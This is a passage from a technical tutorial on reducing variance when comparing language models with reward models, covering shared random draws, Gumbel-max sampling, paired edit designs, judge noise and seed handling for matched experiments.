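| Same prompts, independent draws | 0.42 | 0.029 |
| Same prompts, same draws | 0.22 | 0.021 |

With shared draws, a paired test at the 5 percent level would need about 690 prompts to detect the effect 80 percent of the time, compared with about 1,320 with independent draws. In this example, C can be at most 0.20, which happens when the two conditions' sampling noise is identical. The variance would then be V_d, or 0.02, the lowest that sharing draws can make it.

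Only covariance within a prompt counts towards C. Across all prompts and draws, the two conditions' scores have a covariance of

Cov(Y_0, Y_1) = Cov(m_0(x), m_1(x)) + C = 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90

The 0.80 comes from sharing the prompt, so the experimenter gets that benefit even with independent draws. Crediting a correlation of about 0.9 between the two columns of scores to the shared draws would overstate their contribution many times over. An experimenter can measure C in a pilot by generating at least two matched pairs of responses per prompt, computing the sample covariance of the pairs on each prompt, and averaging over prompts.

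*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies common random numbers to language models. In its Proposition 1, moving from shared to independent draws adds 2 Cov(Y_0, Y_1) to the variance of the difference. This is correct for a single fixed prompt, but the paper states it for prompts drawn at random, where the covariance as printed includes the between-prompt part. In the running example, the printed formula gives a variance of 0.22 + 2 × 0.90 = 2.02 with independent draws, which is the variance when the two conditions are scored on different prompts. The correct figure for the same prompts is 0.22 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.42.

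The error comes from a step in the proof that treats two scores with independent draws as uncorrelated, even though they share a prompt. Reading the covariance as C corrects the formula. The proof of the paper's next proposition already adds up the covariance prompt by prompt, so that proposition still holds.

### Gumbel-max sampling

At each step, a sampler has to turn the model's token probabilities and some random numbers into one token. Gumbel-max sampling does it as follows:

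1. For every token t in the vocabulary, draw a random number v(t) between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to g(t) = −log(−log v(t)), which statisticians call Gumbel noise.
3. Add the logarithm of the token's probability, giving log p(t) + g(t).
4. Pick the token with the largest total.

This picks each token with exactly the probability p(t). The quantity E(t) = −log v(t) follows an exponential distribution, the usual model for the waiting time until a random event. The total in step 3 equals −log(E(t)/p(t)), so the token with the smallest E(t)/p(t) has the largest total. Each E(t)/p(t) is itself a random waiting time, with rate p(t). The chance that a given token has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is p(t) because the rates add up to 1.

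Both conditions use the same noise g(t) at each position in the response. Each condition adds its own log probabilities to the noise and picks the token with the highest total. If the probabilities are equal, both conditions pick the same token. If they differ slightly, the choice changes only where the top token's total was barely higher than another's.

Gumbel-max sampling also has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose condition 0 picks token A, and moving to condition 1 multiplies A's probability by at least as much as B's. Then condition 1 can't pick B on the same draws, because A's total was already ahead of B's and the move adds at least as much to A's total as to B's. For example, if A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and B's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, any draw that gave A before still gives A.

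Not every sampler has this property. Inversion, for example, lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token on which a single random number lands. Take three tokens with these probabilities:

| Token | Condition 0 | Condition 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In condition 0, B covers 0.3 to 0.6, so the random number 0.55 lands on B. In condition 1, B covers 0.1 to 0.5, so the same number lands on C, even though B's probability grew by a larger factor than C's. Glasserman and Yao show that inversion is the best choice when the outcomes are numbers, because it always turns a larger draw into a larger outcome. Tokens have no such order, so this result doesn't apply to them.

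### How often the two conditions pick the same token

The limit on agreement depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences:

T = ½ Σ_t |p_1(t) − p_0(t)|

No sampler can make the two conditions agree with probability above 1 − T. A sampler that uses both sets of probabilities can reach this limit, but when the conditions run separately, each has only its own. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) studies how two people with different distributions can try to pick the same item without communicating. It compares Gumbel sampling with an older method, Weighted MinHash, which has the best worst-case agreement possible without communication. For every pair of distributions, Gumbel sampling produces agreement at least as often as Weighted MinHash.

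The alarm clocks also give the exact agreement. Both conditions pick token t if t's clock goes off first in both races, which happens with probability

P(both pick t) = 1 / Σ_s max( p_0(s)/p_0(t), p_1(s)/p_1(t) )

Every term in the sum is at most max(p_0(s), p_1(s)) divided by min(p_0(t), p_1(t)). Over the whole vocabulary, the larger of the two probabilities adds up to 1 + T and the smaller to 1 − T. Summing over t therefore gives a lower bound to go with the upper one:

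(1 − T)/(1 + T) ≤ P(same token) ≤ 1 − T

In the three-token example, T is 0.2, so the agreement must be between 0.67 and 0.80. Gumbel-max sampling gives 0.79 and inversion gives 0.70. For small T, the lower bound is about 1 − 2T, so in the worst case the conditions pick different tokens about twice as often as with the best possible sampler.

### A one-token answer

Suppose a prompt has a yes-or-no answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The model answers correctly with probability 0.6 in condition 0 and 0.7 in condition 1. With shared draws, counterfactual stability means the model is correct in condition 1 whenever it is correct in condition 0.

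| Outcome | Independent draws | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Only condition 1 correct | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Only condition 0 correct | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Both wrong | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The mean difference is the same in both columns. With shared draws, it comes entirely from the 10 percent of draws on which the intervention changes the answer. With independent draws, 46 percent of the comparisons show a difference, and most of those differences cancel out. The covariance with shared draws is 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, and subtracting twice this from the independent-draw variance of 0.45 gives a variance of 0.09. Independent draws would therefore need five times as many responses for the same precision.

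Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared draws always reduce the variance in this two-answer setting if the sampler is counterfactually stable. As they acknowledge, sampling is unnecessary here because the experimenter could read the probabilities 0.6 and 0.7 from the model. The case is useful mainly because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

They also prove a reduction for larger vocabularies with one correct token, provided that the two models' probabilities are close enough, though they don't say how close. The classical condition on increasing outputs suggests that closeness isn't needed for Gumbel-max sampling. With either model, a larger noise value on the correct token can only help that token win, and a larger value on any other token can only hurt its chances. Both scores therefore move in the same direction, if they move at all, so their covariance can't be negative however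 different the models are. For example, if two models each pick the correct token half the time, the agreement formula shows that both pick it on at least a third of shared draws, compared with a quarter of independent ones.

This argument doesn't extend to reward scores, which take many values. Suppose three one-token answers score 1, 0 and −1. In condition 0, the answers scoring 1 and 0 are equally likely, and in condition 1, those scoring 0 and −1 are equally likely. More noise on the middle answer lowers the score in condition 0 and raises it in condition 1, so shared draws increase the variance of the difference from 0.50 to 0.67. Two versions of one model would rarely differ this much, but the example shows that C isn't guaranteed to be positive, so it should be measured.

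### Long responses drift apart

Most responses are much longer than one token. The two conditions start with the same noise and similar probabilities, so they may produce the same text for a while, but eventually they pick different tokens. From then on, they continue different texts, and the shared noise is added to probabilities that may have little in common.

If the conditions agree on each token with probability 0.99, they agree on 100 tokens in a row with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The table gives the share of identical responses at other lengths and agreement rates.

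| Agreement per token | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

These figures assume the same rate of agreement at every position. In real text, many tokens are nearly certain and a few have several plausible options, so most disagreements probably occur at those few.

The two responses can also become misaligned, like Kahn and Mann's two bombing campaigns. If one response contains an extra word, the same phrase may follow in both but start one position later in that response, where it is sampled with different random draws. Glasserman and Yao's main practical advice for simulations is to look at what happens when events change order, and in a written response a single extra token moves everything after it.

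To estimate C roughly, suppose that matched responses are either identical, and so get the same score, or different, with unrelated scores. C is then roughly the share of identical responses times the sampling variance. With 99 percent agreement per token, about 37 percent of 100-token responses would be identical, so C would be 0.37 × 0.20, or about 0.07, and the running example's paired variance would fall from 0.42 to 0.27. Under the same assumption, the C of 0.10 used above would require half the responses to be identical, or 99.3 percent agreement per token. For 500-token responses, 99 percent agreement would barely reduce the variance.

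The assumption probably understates the correlation between the scores of responses that differ. If two responses share their first 50 tokens, those tokens may already determine whether the model refuses the request, or which method it uses on a mathematics problem, so the scores may remain correlated even if the wording differs afterwards. But some interventions act from the first token. A system prompt that asks for brief answers may change the opening of nearly every response, leaving little shared text to produce a covariance.

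### Savings measured on benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested shared draws on six models from Meta's Llama family. Three were ordinary models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The other three were quantized versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, which store its weights at lower precision (one at 8 bits and two at 4 bits) to save memory. A quantized model behaves almost like the original, so comparing the two resembles testing a small intervention on a single model.

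The main test used MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A system prompt told the models to reply with only a single letter. The researchers ran every question at a temperature of 0.7, ten times with shared Gumbel noise and ten times with independent noise, using a new seed for each repetition. Both versions compared the models on the same questions, so any benefit from sharing the noise was in addition to the benefit of pairing by question.

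They used subsampling to measure how many fewer samples shared draws need. For the 1-billion and 3-billion models on college computer science questions, they took the average difference over 1,000 samples as the true value. They then drew smaller subsamples, 1,000 times at each size, and recorded how far each estimate was from that value. Shared draws needed 40 percent fewer samples than independent draws to bring the typical error down to about 0.034. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75 percent. They report similar patterns in other subject areas and in the Mistral and Qwen model families.

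If the required sample size is proportional to the variance, these savings equal the ratio of 2C to V_d + W_0 + W_1, the paired variance with independent draws. That ratio was 40 percent for the 1-billion and 3-billion models and up to 75 percent for the closest pairs. In the running example it is 0.20/0.42, or 48 percent, so the example's C of 0.10 would be plausible if reward scores on full-length responses behaved like one-letter answers.

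This condition may not hold for longer answers, which can diverge in ways that one-letter answers can't. On HumanEval, where the models wrote short programs, shared draws helped only pairs of very similar models, such as the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version. Other pairs showed no positive correlation and needed as many samples as with independent draws.

The same split appeared on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, even though the system prompt there asked for a single number. Length alone can't explain the missing gains, then. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that models get some problems wrong on almost every attempt when they can't write out their working, so their scores on those problems vary little and there is little noise to cancel.

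All three benchmarks score answers as right or wrong. The variance formula also applies to reward scores, but these experiments don't show how large C is for a reward model scoring responses several paragraphs long. An experimenter relying on shared draws needs a pilot with the actual prompts, response lengths and reward model.

### Fixed seeds and averaging

Wang lists fixing the random seed as one way to reduce sampling noise, but calls it "brittle" and says it works only on the exact same model. Wang prefers averaging over many responses, although neither method changes the expected score.

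This objection is strongest when the goal is a stable score for a single model. Running the same model twice with the same seed gives the same responses, which hides the noise, but the score still depends by chance on that seed. A slightly different model may produce different text, so the same seed may affect its score differently. The drift calculation supports Wang here, because at 99 percent agreement per token, 63 percent of 100-token responses change.

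With common random numbers, the experimenter gives each of many random draws to both conditions. The scores need only be correlated on average, even if many individual responses change. The scores for the 37 percent of responses that stay the same would still cancel exactly. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found useful savings between models that were close but not identical, and almost none between models that were very different, so their results fit Wang's warning only for dissimilar models.

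An experimenter doesn't have to choose between averaging and sharing draws. With K matched pairs of responses per prompt, and new draws for each pair, the variance of the average difference on a prompt is

V_d + (W_0 + W_1 − 2C)/K

| Pairs per prompt, K | Independent draws | Shared draws, C = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.045 |

In the running example, sharing draws helps exactly as much as doubling the number of responses per prompt. The advantage shrinks in absolute terms as K grows, because V_d stays at 0.02 no matter how many responses the experimenter generates.

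Averaging is more dependable because it reduces sampling noise however the interventions change the text. The benefit of sharing draws depends on C, but sharing requires no extra responses. If C is zero, precision is the same as with independent draws. The standard error computed from the paired differences already accounts for any covariance.

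## Paired designs for four reward-model questions

Pairing also works for questions about the reward model itself. An experimenter can score a response and an edited copy of it, or score the same responses with two reward models. The table lists four common questions and what to hold fixed for each.

| Question | Same in both conditions | What changes | Quantity for each prompt | Does the sampling seed matter? | Main threat |
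|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a change to the language model raise its scores? | Prompt, reward model and, where possible, random draws | Language model | Y_1 − Y_0 | Yes | The reward model reacts to side effects, such as longer responses |
| Does a feature of the text affect the score? | Prompt, reward model, the rest of the response | One feature of the response | Score with the feature minus score without it | Only if a language model does the editing | The edit changes other things too |
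| Do two reward models judge differently? | Prompts and responses | Reward model | Difference between two rescaled score gaps | No | The models use different scales and offsets |
| Does a new system prompt raise scores? | User's prompt, language model, reward model and, where possible, random draws | System prompt | Y_1 − Y_0, with both responses scored under the user's prompt | Yes | Scoring each response under a different prompt |

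The seed column assumes that the reward model always gives the same text the same score. Language model judges often don't, which adds noise to all four designs.

### Two language models, one reward model

The intervention here, such as fine-tuning, quantisation or a steering vector, changes how the language model writes but not the prompt. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it writes. Each difference Y_1(x,u) − Y_0(x,u) cancels the prompt offset, and the average of the differences estimates D. Sharing the draws should help most with quantisation and weak steering, which leave most token probabilities nearly unchanged.

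D is a change in reward score, which isn't always a change in quality. A steering vector meant to make a model more honest might also make it more hesitant, and many reward models penalise hesitant answers. Pairing can't separate the two effects, because both occur on every prompt.

Even a change in writing style might shift the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 responses with five reward models. They also measured how likely each response was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. The reward scores correlated weakly with this measure of familiar style, at about 0.1 on average, but some pairs of reward model and language model reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. Fine-tuning that moves a model towards a style the reward model scores highly could therefore raise its scores without improving its answers. These are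 only correlations, and responses in a familiar style may also differ in quality, so an experimenter has to edit the text directly to find out what changes a reward model's scores.

### A response and its edited version

One way to test whether a reward model prefers a feature, such as length, is to edit responses to change that feature and score both versions. This keeps the prompt and most of the content fixed. If the edit changes only the intended feature, the average difference measures its effect on the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a dataset doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long responses may also be more accurate or better formatted.

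Language models can do the editing, but they rarely change only what the instructions ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature it was supposed to change. They therefore rewrite each response to change the feature, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

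To see why this works, suppose the score is the sum of two parts. The first, f_a, depends on the feature (a = 1 if present, 0 if absent) and on content the rewriter leaves alone. The second, g(e), depends on incidental details e that the rewriter might change, such as typos. Start with a response that has the feature. The first rewrite removes the feature and turns the details e into e′. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives

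[f_1 + g(e)] − [f_0 + g(e′)] = (f_1 − f_0) + [g(e) − g(e′)]

The last bracket is the error from unintended edits. The second rewrite restores the feature and produces new details e″. Comparing the two rewrites gives

[f_1 + g(e″)] − [f_0 + g(e′)] = (f_1 − f_0) + [g(e″) − g(e′)]

Both e′ and e″ come from the rewriter. If its side effects follow the same distribution in both directions, the last bracketed term averages to zero.

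Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew with the share of typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

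Reber and colleagues also applied double rewriting to several leading reward models. Simply comparing averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and they suggest that much of the apparent preference for long responses may come from how people measure it. Double rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

The method rests on two assumptions that can fail. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, but a model may add new claims when asked to lengthen a response and not when asked to shorten one. Second, the two parts of the score must add up without interacting, which would be false if the reward model penalised typos more heavily in formal writing than in casual writing. As a check, an experimenter can read a sample of the rewrites and compare the scores of the original responses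 with those of the second rewrites. A large gap means that the rewriter is changing something else that affects the score, but it doesn't show whether those changes cancel.

Some text features, such as formatting, don't need a rewriter. An experimenter can remove bold type and bullet points without changing the words. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and then copy each one without the markup. An automatic check confirmed that the plain versions contained no formatting symbols, and the researchers read 50 random pairs to confirm that the content matched. They used the pairs to find the internal features that reward models use to detect Markdown. Suppressing those features in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style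 misleads reward models.

Fein and colleagues used edited responses to test for several biases. For length, they collected three answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems: a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length didn't matter, the two columns below would be equal.

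| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The oldest model strongly favours verbose answers, while the four newer ones penalise them. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data chosen to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected.

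The simple comparison would have suggested the opposite. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the same four newer models tended to score longer responses higher, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. Longer responses on that benchmark may be better, or the models may penalise length only in mathematics.

The verbose answers also came from a single rewrite by a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so some of the penalty could reflect mistakes or padding that the model added. A second rewrite back to a concise answer would help check this.

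Their test of hedging avoids the problem by putting the same words, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", before the answer. When the correct answer carried this hedge and the incorrect one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. An experimenter could test for flattery the same way, by adding one fixed sentence of praise to every response.

### Two reward models, the same responses

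A team replacing its reward model may want to know whether the new one judges responses differently. Both models should score the same stored responses, so that sampling noise from the language model doesn't affect the comparison. But the raw scores of two reward models aren't comparable. Let reward model j score response y to prompt x as

r_j(x,y) = λ_j q_j(x,y) + c_j(x)

where q_j is its judgement on a common scale, λ_j is the size of its units and c_j(x) is its prompt offset. The raw difference on one response is

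r_1(x,y) − r_0(x,y) = λ_1 q_1(x,y) − λ_0 q_0(x,y) + c_1(x) − c_0(x)

This includes the difference between the two offsets, which may be large and tells us nothing about the response. To remove it, take two responses, y_A and y_B, to the same prompt and compare the gaps between their scores:

[r_1(x,y_A) − r_1(x,y_B)] − [r_0(x,y_A) − r_0(x,y_B)]

Each offset appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel and leave

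λ_1[q_1(x,y_A) − q_1(x,y_B)] − λ_0[q_0(x,y_A) − q_0(x,y_B)]

The scales λ_1 and λ_0 remain. Dividing each model's gaps by their typical size across all prompts, such as their root mean square, puts them in comparable units. Suppose the old model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.7, a gap of 0.5, and the new one scores them 31 and 28, a gap of 3. If typical gaps are 0.5 for the old model and 6 for the new one, the rescaled gaps are 1.0 and 0.5. The new model's preference is then half as strong as the old one's, although its raw gap is six times as large.

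The scales of real reward models differ by at least this much. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between good and bad responses of 10.68 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.81 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The first gap is nearly four times the second, but the models' accuracies were much closer, at 85.4 and 79.8 percent. The scale can also change within one network. When they removed the internal direction associated with hedging from Skywork-Qwen-8B, its average gap shrank to 7.64 while its accuracy rose slightly to 86.0 percent. Comparing raw gaps would make the edited model look worse at telling good responses from bad.

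The rescaling factor should be the same for every prompt. *DARC* (2026) instead centres and rescales each reward model's scores separately on each prompt. This works when there are many scores per prompt, but with only two, the rescaled gap is always plus or minus √2, whatever its original size, so it shows only which score was higher.

Ranking accuracy avoids the problem of scale if the dataset records which response is better. Each reward model gets 1 for a prompt if it ranks the better response higher and 0 if it doesn't, so the paired difference is 1, 0 or −1. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, take this approach and use raw gaps only within a single model. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 before converting them to preferences, but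 the preferences would be the same without this step because rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

Even accuracy can mislead if the prompt doesn't clearly say what the reward model should look for. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five reward models on matched pairs of short moral scenarios, where the better response describes the acceptable action. With a generic prompt, accuracy ranged from 39.4 to 89.3 percent. With a prompt that stated the task, it ranged from 95.9 to 99.6 percent. Most of the apparent difference in moral judgement therefore came from how the models handled an unclear prompt. Repeating the comparison with a second wording is an easy way to detect this.

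### An intervention that changes the prompt

A new system prompt changes the language model's input. The reward model also takes a prompt, and the experimenter has to decide which one to give it. Scoring each response under the prompt that produced it brings the offset back.

Let x be the user's prompt and x_s the same prompt with system prompt s in front. The language model writes y_0 after reading x and y_1 after reading x_s. Write the reward score as r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x), where c(x) is the offset. Scoring each response under its own prompt gives

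r(x_s,y_1) − r(x,y_0) = q(x_s,y_1) − q(x,y_0) + c(x_s) − c(x)

The two offsets belong to different prompts and don't cancel. Scoring both responses under the user's prompt gives

r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_0) = q(x,y_1) − q(x,y_0)

and the offset is gone. The system prompt can now affect the score only by changing the response.

The error from mismatched prompts can easily exceed the effect. In the running example, D is 0.05. If adding the system prompt lowered the offset by 0.10 on every prompt, the measured difference would be −0.05, making a helpful intervention look harmful. Using more prompts would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate but would not correct the error. A change of 0.10 is plausible because a system prompt makes every prompt longer, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's score gaps between shorter and longer prompts span a range that includes 0.10. Those gaps compare different prompts,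 so they are only a rough guide to the effect of lengthening a single prompt.

The choice of scoring prompt also changes what counts as a good response. If the system prompt asks for one-sentence answers, a detailed answer breaks an instruction under x_s but may be what the user wanted under x. Scoring both responses under x tests whether the system prompt leads to better answers to the user's question. If the system prompt contains facts needed to judge the answer, such as a shop's refund policy, the experimenter can score both responses under x_s instead. The offset cancels with either scoring prompt, as long as both responses are scored under the same one.

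The same rule can be used to test how a user's opinion affects a reward model. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's wrong guess to the prompt. They compared the possible answers under this new prompt, so the prompt's offset cancelled. The reward models preferred the user's wrong answer on 24 to 63 percent of the questions.

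### System prompts and sampling noise

The effect of a system prompt may also be small compared with sampling noise. Gao and colleagues worked out how much of the variation in scores between system prompts is real rather than noise. They scored responses only on whether they answered the user's question correctly, which follows the rule above.

Suppose S system prompts each answer the same N user prompts K times. Let V_S be the variance of their true average scores. Let W be the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct response for one combination of system prompt and user prompt. In the notation used here, the expected variance of the S measured averages is

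V_S + ((S − 1)/S) · W/(NK)

The first term reflects real differences between system prompts. The second is sampling noise, which is inversely proportional to the total number of responses, NK. With two system prompts, V_S is D²/4, where D is the average effect on those N prompts.

To estimate both terms, the researchers had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 write 16 system prompts and tested them on 64 IFBench training prompts and the 30 AIME problems from 2024. For a single user prompt, sampling noise was the larger term only on AIME. If W were 0.10, one response to each of the 30 AIME problems would give each system prompt's score a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which would hide most differences between sensible system prompts.

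Adding user prompts reduced both V_S and the noise. With K fixed, the ratio of V_S to the noise fell on AIME as the number of problems grew but stayed constant on IFBench. Gao and colleagues conclude that a system prompt that helps on one IFBench prompt tends to help on the others. A constant ratio is weak evidence for this, because the ratio would also be constant if the effects on different prompts were completely unrelated. In that case, V_S and the noise would both fall in proportion to 1/N. A benefit shared across prompts should make the ratio rise.

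The training results are better evidence. Training a model to write system prompts on all 64 IFBench prompts raised accuracy on new prompts from 35.0 to 39.5 percent. On AIME, training on all 30 problems barely changed accuracy on the 2025 problems, from 47.0 to 47.2 percent, but training on two problems with a high V_S raised it to 54.0 percent.

Choosing prompts on which the conditions differ most is a reasonable way to search for a good system prompt, but it would give a poor estimate of D because the selected prompts don't represent the population. The final comparison needs a fresh random sample. Gao and colleagues tested their AIME system prompts on problems from later years.

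### Judges that give random scores

W_a already includes the randomness in a language model judge's scores, but it helps to separate this from the randomness in the responses. Let G_a be the variance from generating the response and J_a the variance from judging it, so that W_a = G_a + J_a. If the experimenter generates K responses per prompt in each condition and judges each one L times, all with independent draws, the variance of the average difference on a prompt is

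V_d + (G_0 + G_1)/K + (J_0 + J_1)/(KL)

Suppose the running example's sampling variance of 0.20 consists of 0.15 from generation and 0.05 from judging. Judging each response five times lowers the variance of a difference from 0.42 to 0.34. Generating five responses and judging each once lowers that variance to 0.10, with the same number of judgements but more text to generate. Repeated judging matters more when the responses are fixed, as when comparing a response with its edited version, because judging is then the only source of random noise.

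Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes much of this noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features (2026)* had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 1.01 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero.

Some noise often remains, probably because the servers running the model group requests differently each time, which changes rounding errors. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. Depending on the judge, 0.13 to 9.7 percent of verdicts flipped between runs. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the noise mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and the leading models were the same in every run. Many neighbouring models in the ranking were still statistically indistinguishable, which Ayyagari attributes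 to the limited number of prompts rather than to the judge.

But temperature zero isn't always the best choice. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority vote over three sampled runs agreed with human ratings better than a single run did on average, and that turning sampling off involved a trade-off between consistency and accuracy.

Repetition can't correct a judge's bias, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out in a study of essay scoring. Pairing removes harshness that applies equally to both responses, because it cancels in the difference, but pairing doesn't remove a preference for one condition's style. A second judge can reveal such a preference. In Yagubyan's experiments, different judges agreed 76 percent of the time, less often than a single judge agreed with itself.

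### A protocol for comparing two language models

Suppose a team has a steering vector that should make its model more helpful and wants to know whether the vector raises reward scores. The experiment below uses the running example's numbers, with a within-prompt covariance of C = 0.10.

1. **Write down the question.** Name the model, the vector and its strength, the reward model and the exact score to report. Describe the population of prompts, such as first messages from users in the past month.
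2. **Draw the prompts.** Take a random sample from that population and remove duplicates. Set aside 100 prompts for a pilot, and don't use any prompts that helped to choose the vector.
3. **Fix the settings.** Use the same system prompt, temperature and maximum response length in both conditions.
4. **Run the pilot.** Generate four matched pairs of responses per prompt, with new draws for each pair, and estimate W_0, W_1, V_d and C. In this example the variance of one difference is 0.22.
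5. **Choose the sample size.** About 690 prompts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. The team uses 800, with one pair of responses each, because new prompts add more precision than extra responses to old ones.
6. **Check the random draws.** Run the unsteered model in both conditions on a few prompts. Every pair of responses should be identical.
7. **Generate the responses.** Run both conditions on all 800 prompts. Keep every response, including refusals and responses cut off at the length limit, because the vector may have caused them.
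8. **Score the responses.** Give the reward model the same prompt text for both responses in a pair, with no label showing which condition produced them.
9. **Calculate the result.** Subtract the baseline score from the steered score on each prompt, then average the 800 differences. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √800, which is about 0.017 here.
10. **Look for side effects.** Compare the two conditions' average length, formatting and rate of refusal. If steered responses are 20 words longer, use edited responses to estimate how much 20 words change the score. A change of 0.01 couldn't explain an effect of 0.05, but a change of 0.04 could explain most of it.
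11. **Report the comparison.** Give the average difference, its confidence interval, N, K, the variance of the differences and the results of the side-effect checks. Publish the scores for each prompt if possible, so that others can repeat the paired analysis.

The main result might read: "On 800 randomly chosen user prompts, steering raised the average reward score by 0.055 baseline standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.09). Steered responses were 20 words longer on average, which accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.055 increase."

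## Keeping the random draws matched in practice

The sample size of 690 prompts in the running example depends on both conditions receiving the same draws. Setting the same sampling seed in both runs doesn't ensure this, and rounding differences can change a response even when the draws match.

### Why the same seed isn't enough

Most pseudorandom number generators step through a sequence fixed by the seed, so the number each call returns depends on how many calls came before it. Suppose a program sets the seed once and answers 500 prompts in order, using one block of draws per token. If the first response is 40 tokens long in condition 0 and 43 in condition 1, the second prompt starts at block 41 in condition 0 and block 44 in condition 1. From then on, the two conditions rarely use the same draws for the same token.

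The random draws in Kahn and Mann's bombing simulations become mismatched in the same way. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how a small change can cause this in a simulated epidemic. If a vaccine prevents one person's infection, the program skips the draw for that person's incubation time, so the next person gets a different number. That person may then fall ill in only one of the runs, although nothing in the model connects the two people. Even a placebo can have this effect if the program makes an extra draw to check whether it worked.

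The estimate of D stays unbiased, but the experimenter loses the covariance C. In the running example, the variance of a difference rises from 0.22 back to 0.42, and an experiment with 690 prompts would detect the effect about 53 percent of the time instead of 80 percent.

The remedy is to compute each draw from a label that describes what the draw is for. Counter-based generators, such as Philox and Threefry, keep no state. They turn a seed and a label into a number, and the same inputs always give the same number. For a language model, the label consists of the prompt, the replicate number (which of the K responses this is) and the token position:

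```
function noise(prompt_id, replicate, position):
    label = hash(prompt_id, replicate, position)
    v = counter_rng(SEED, label, count = vocabulary_size)
    return -log(-log(v))        # one number per token

function respond(condition, prompt_id, replicate):
    response = empty
    for position = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        p = token_probabilities(condition, prompt_id, response)
        g = noise(prompt_id, replicate, position)
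        t = the token with the largest log(p[t]) + g[t]
        add t to response
        if t ends the response: return response
```

This is Gumbel-max sampling, in which the condition affects the probabilities but never the noise. Two easy mistakes make the noise depend on the condition. One is to count positions from the start of the whole input, so a 30-token system prompt shifts every label by 30. The other is to make the prompt's identifier by hashing the full input text, which includes the system prompt.

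Experimenters who can't replace the sampler can compute each request's seed from the prompt and replicate number, and send the same seed in both conditions. The draws then restart with every response, so a difference in length on one prompt can't shift the draws for the next. Within a response, the draws stay aligned only if the sampler uses the same number of draws for each token. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, generally uses a varying number, so it should be turned off.

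### Agents that use tools

For an AI agent that calls tools, the environment is a second source of randomness. A database might time out, or a search might return old data. If a simulator draws these faults from a single random sequence, one extra call by the agent changes the faults on every later call.

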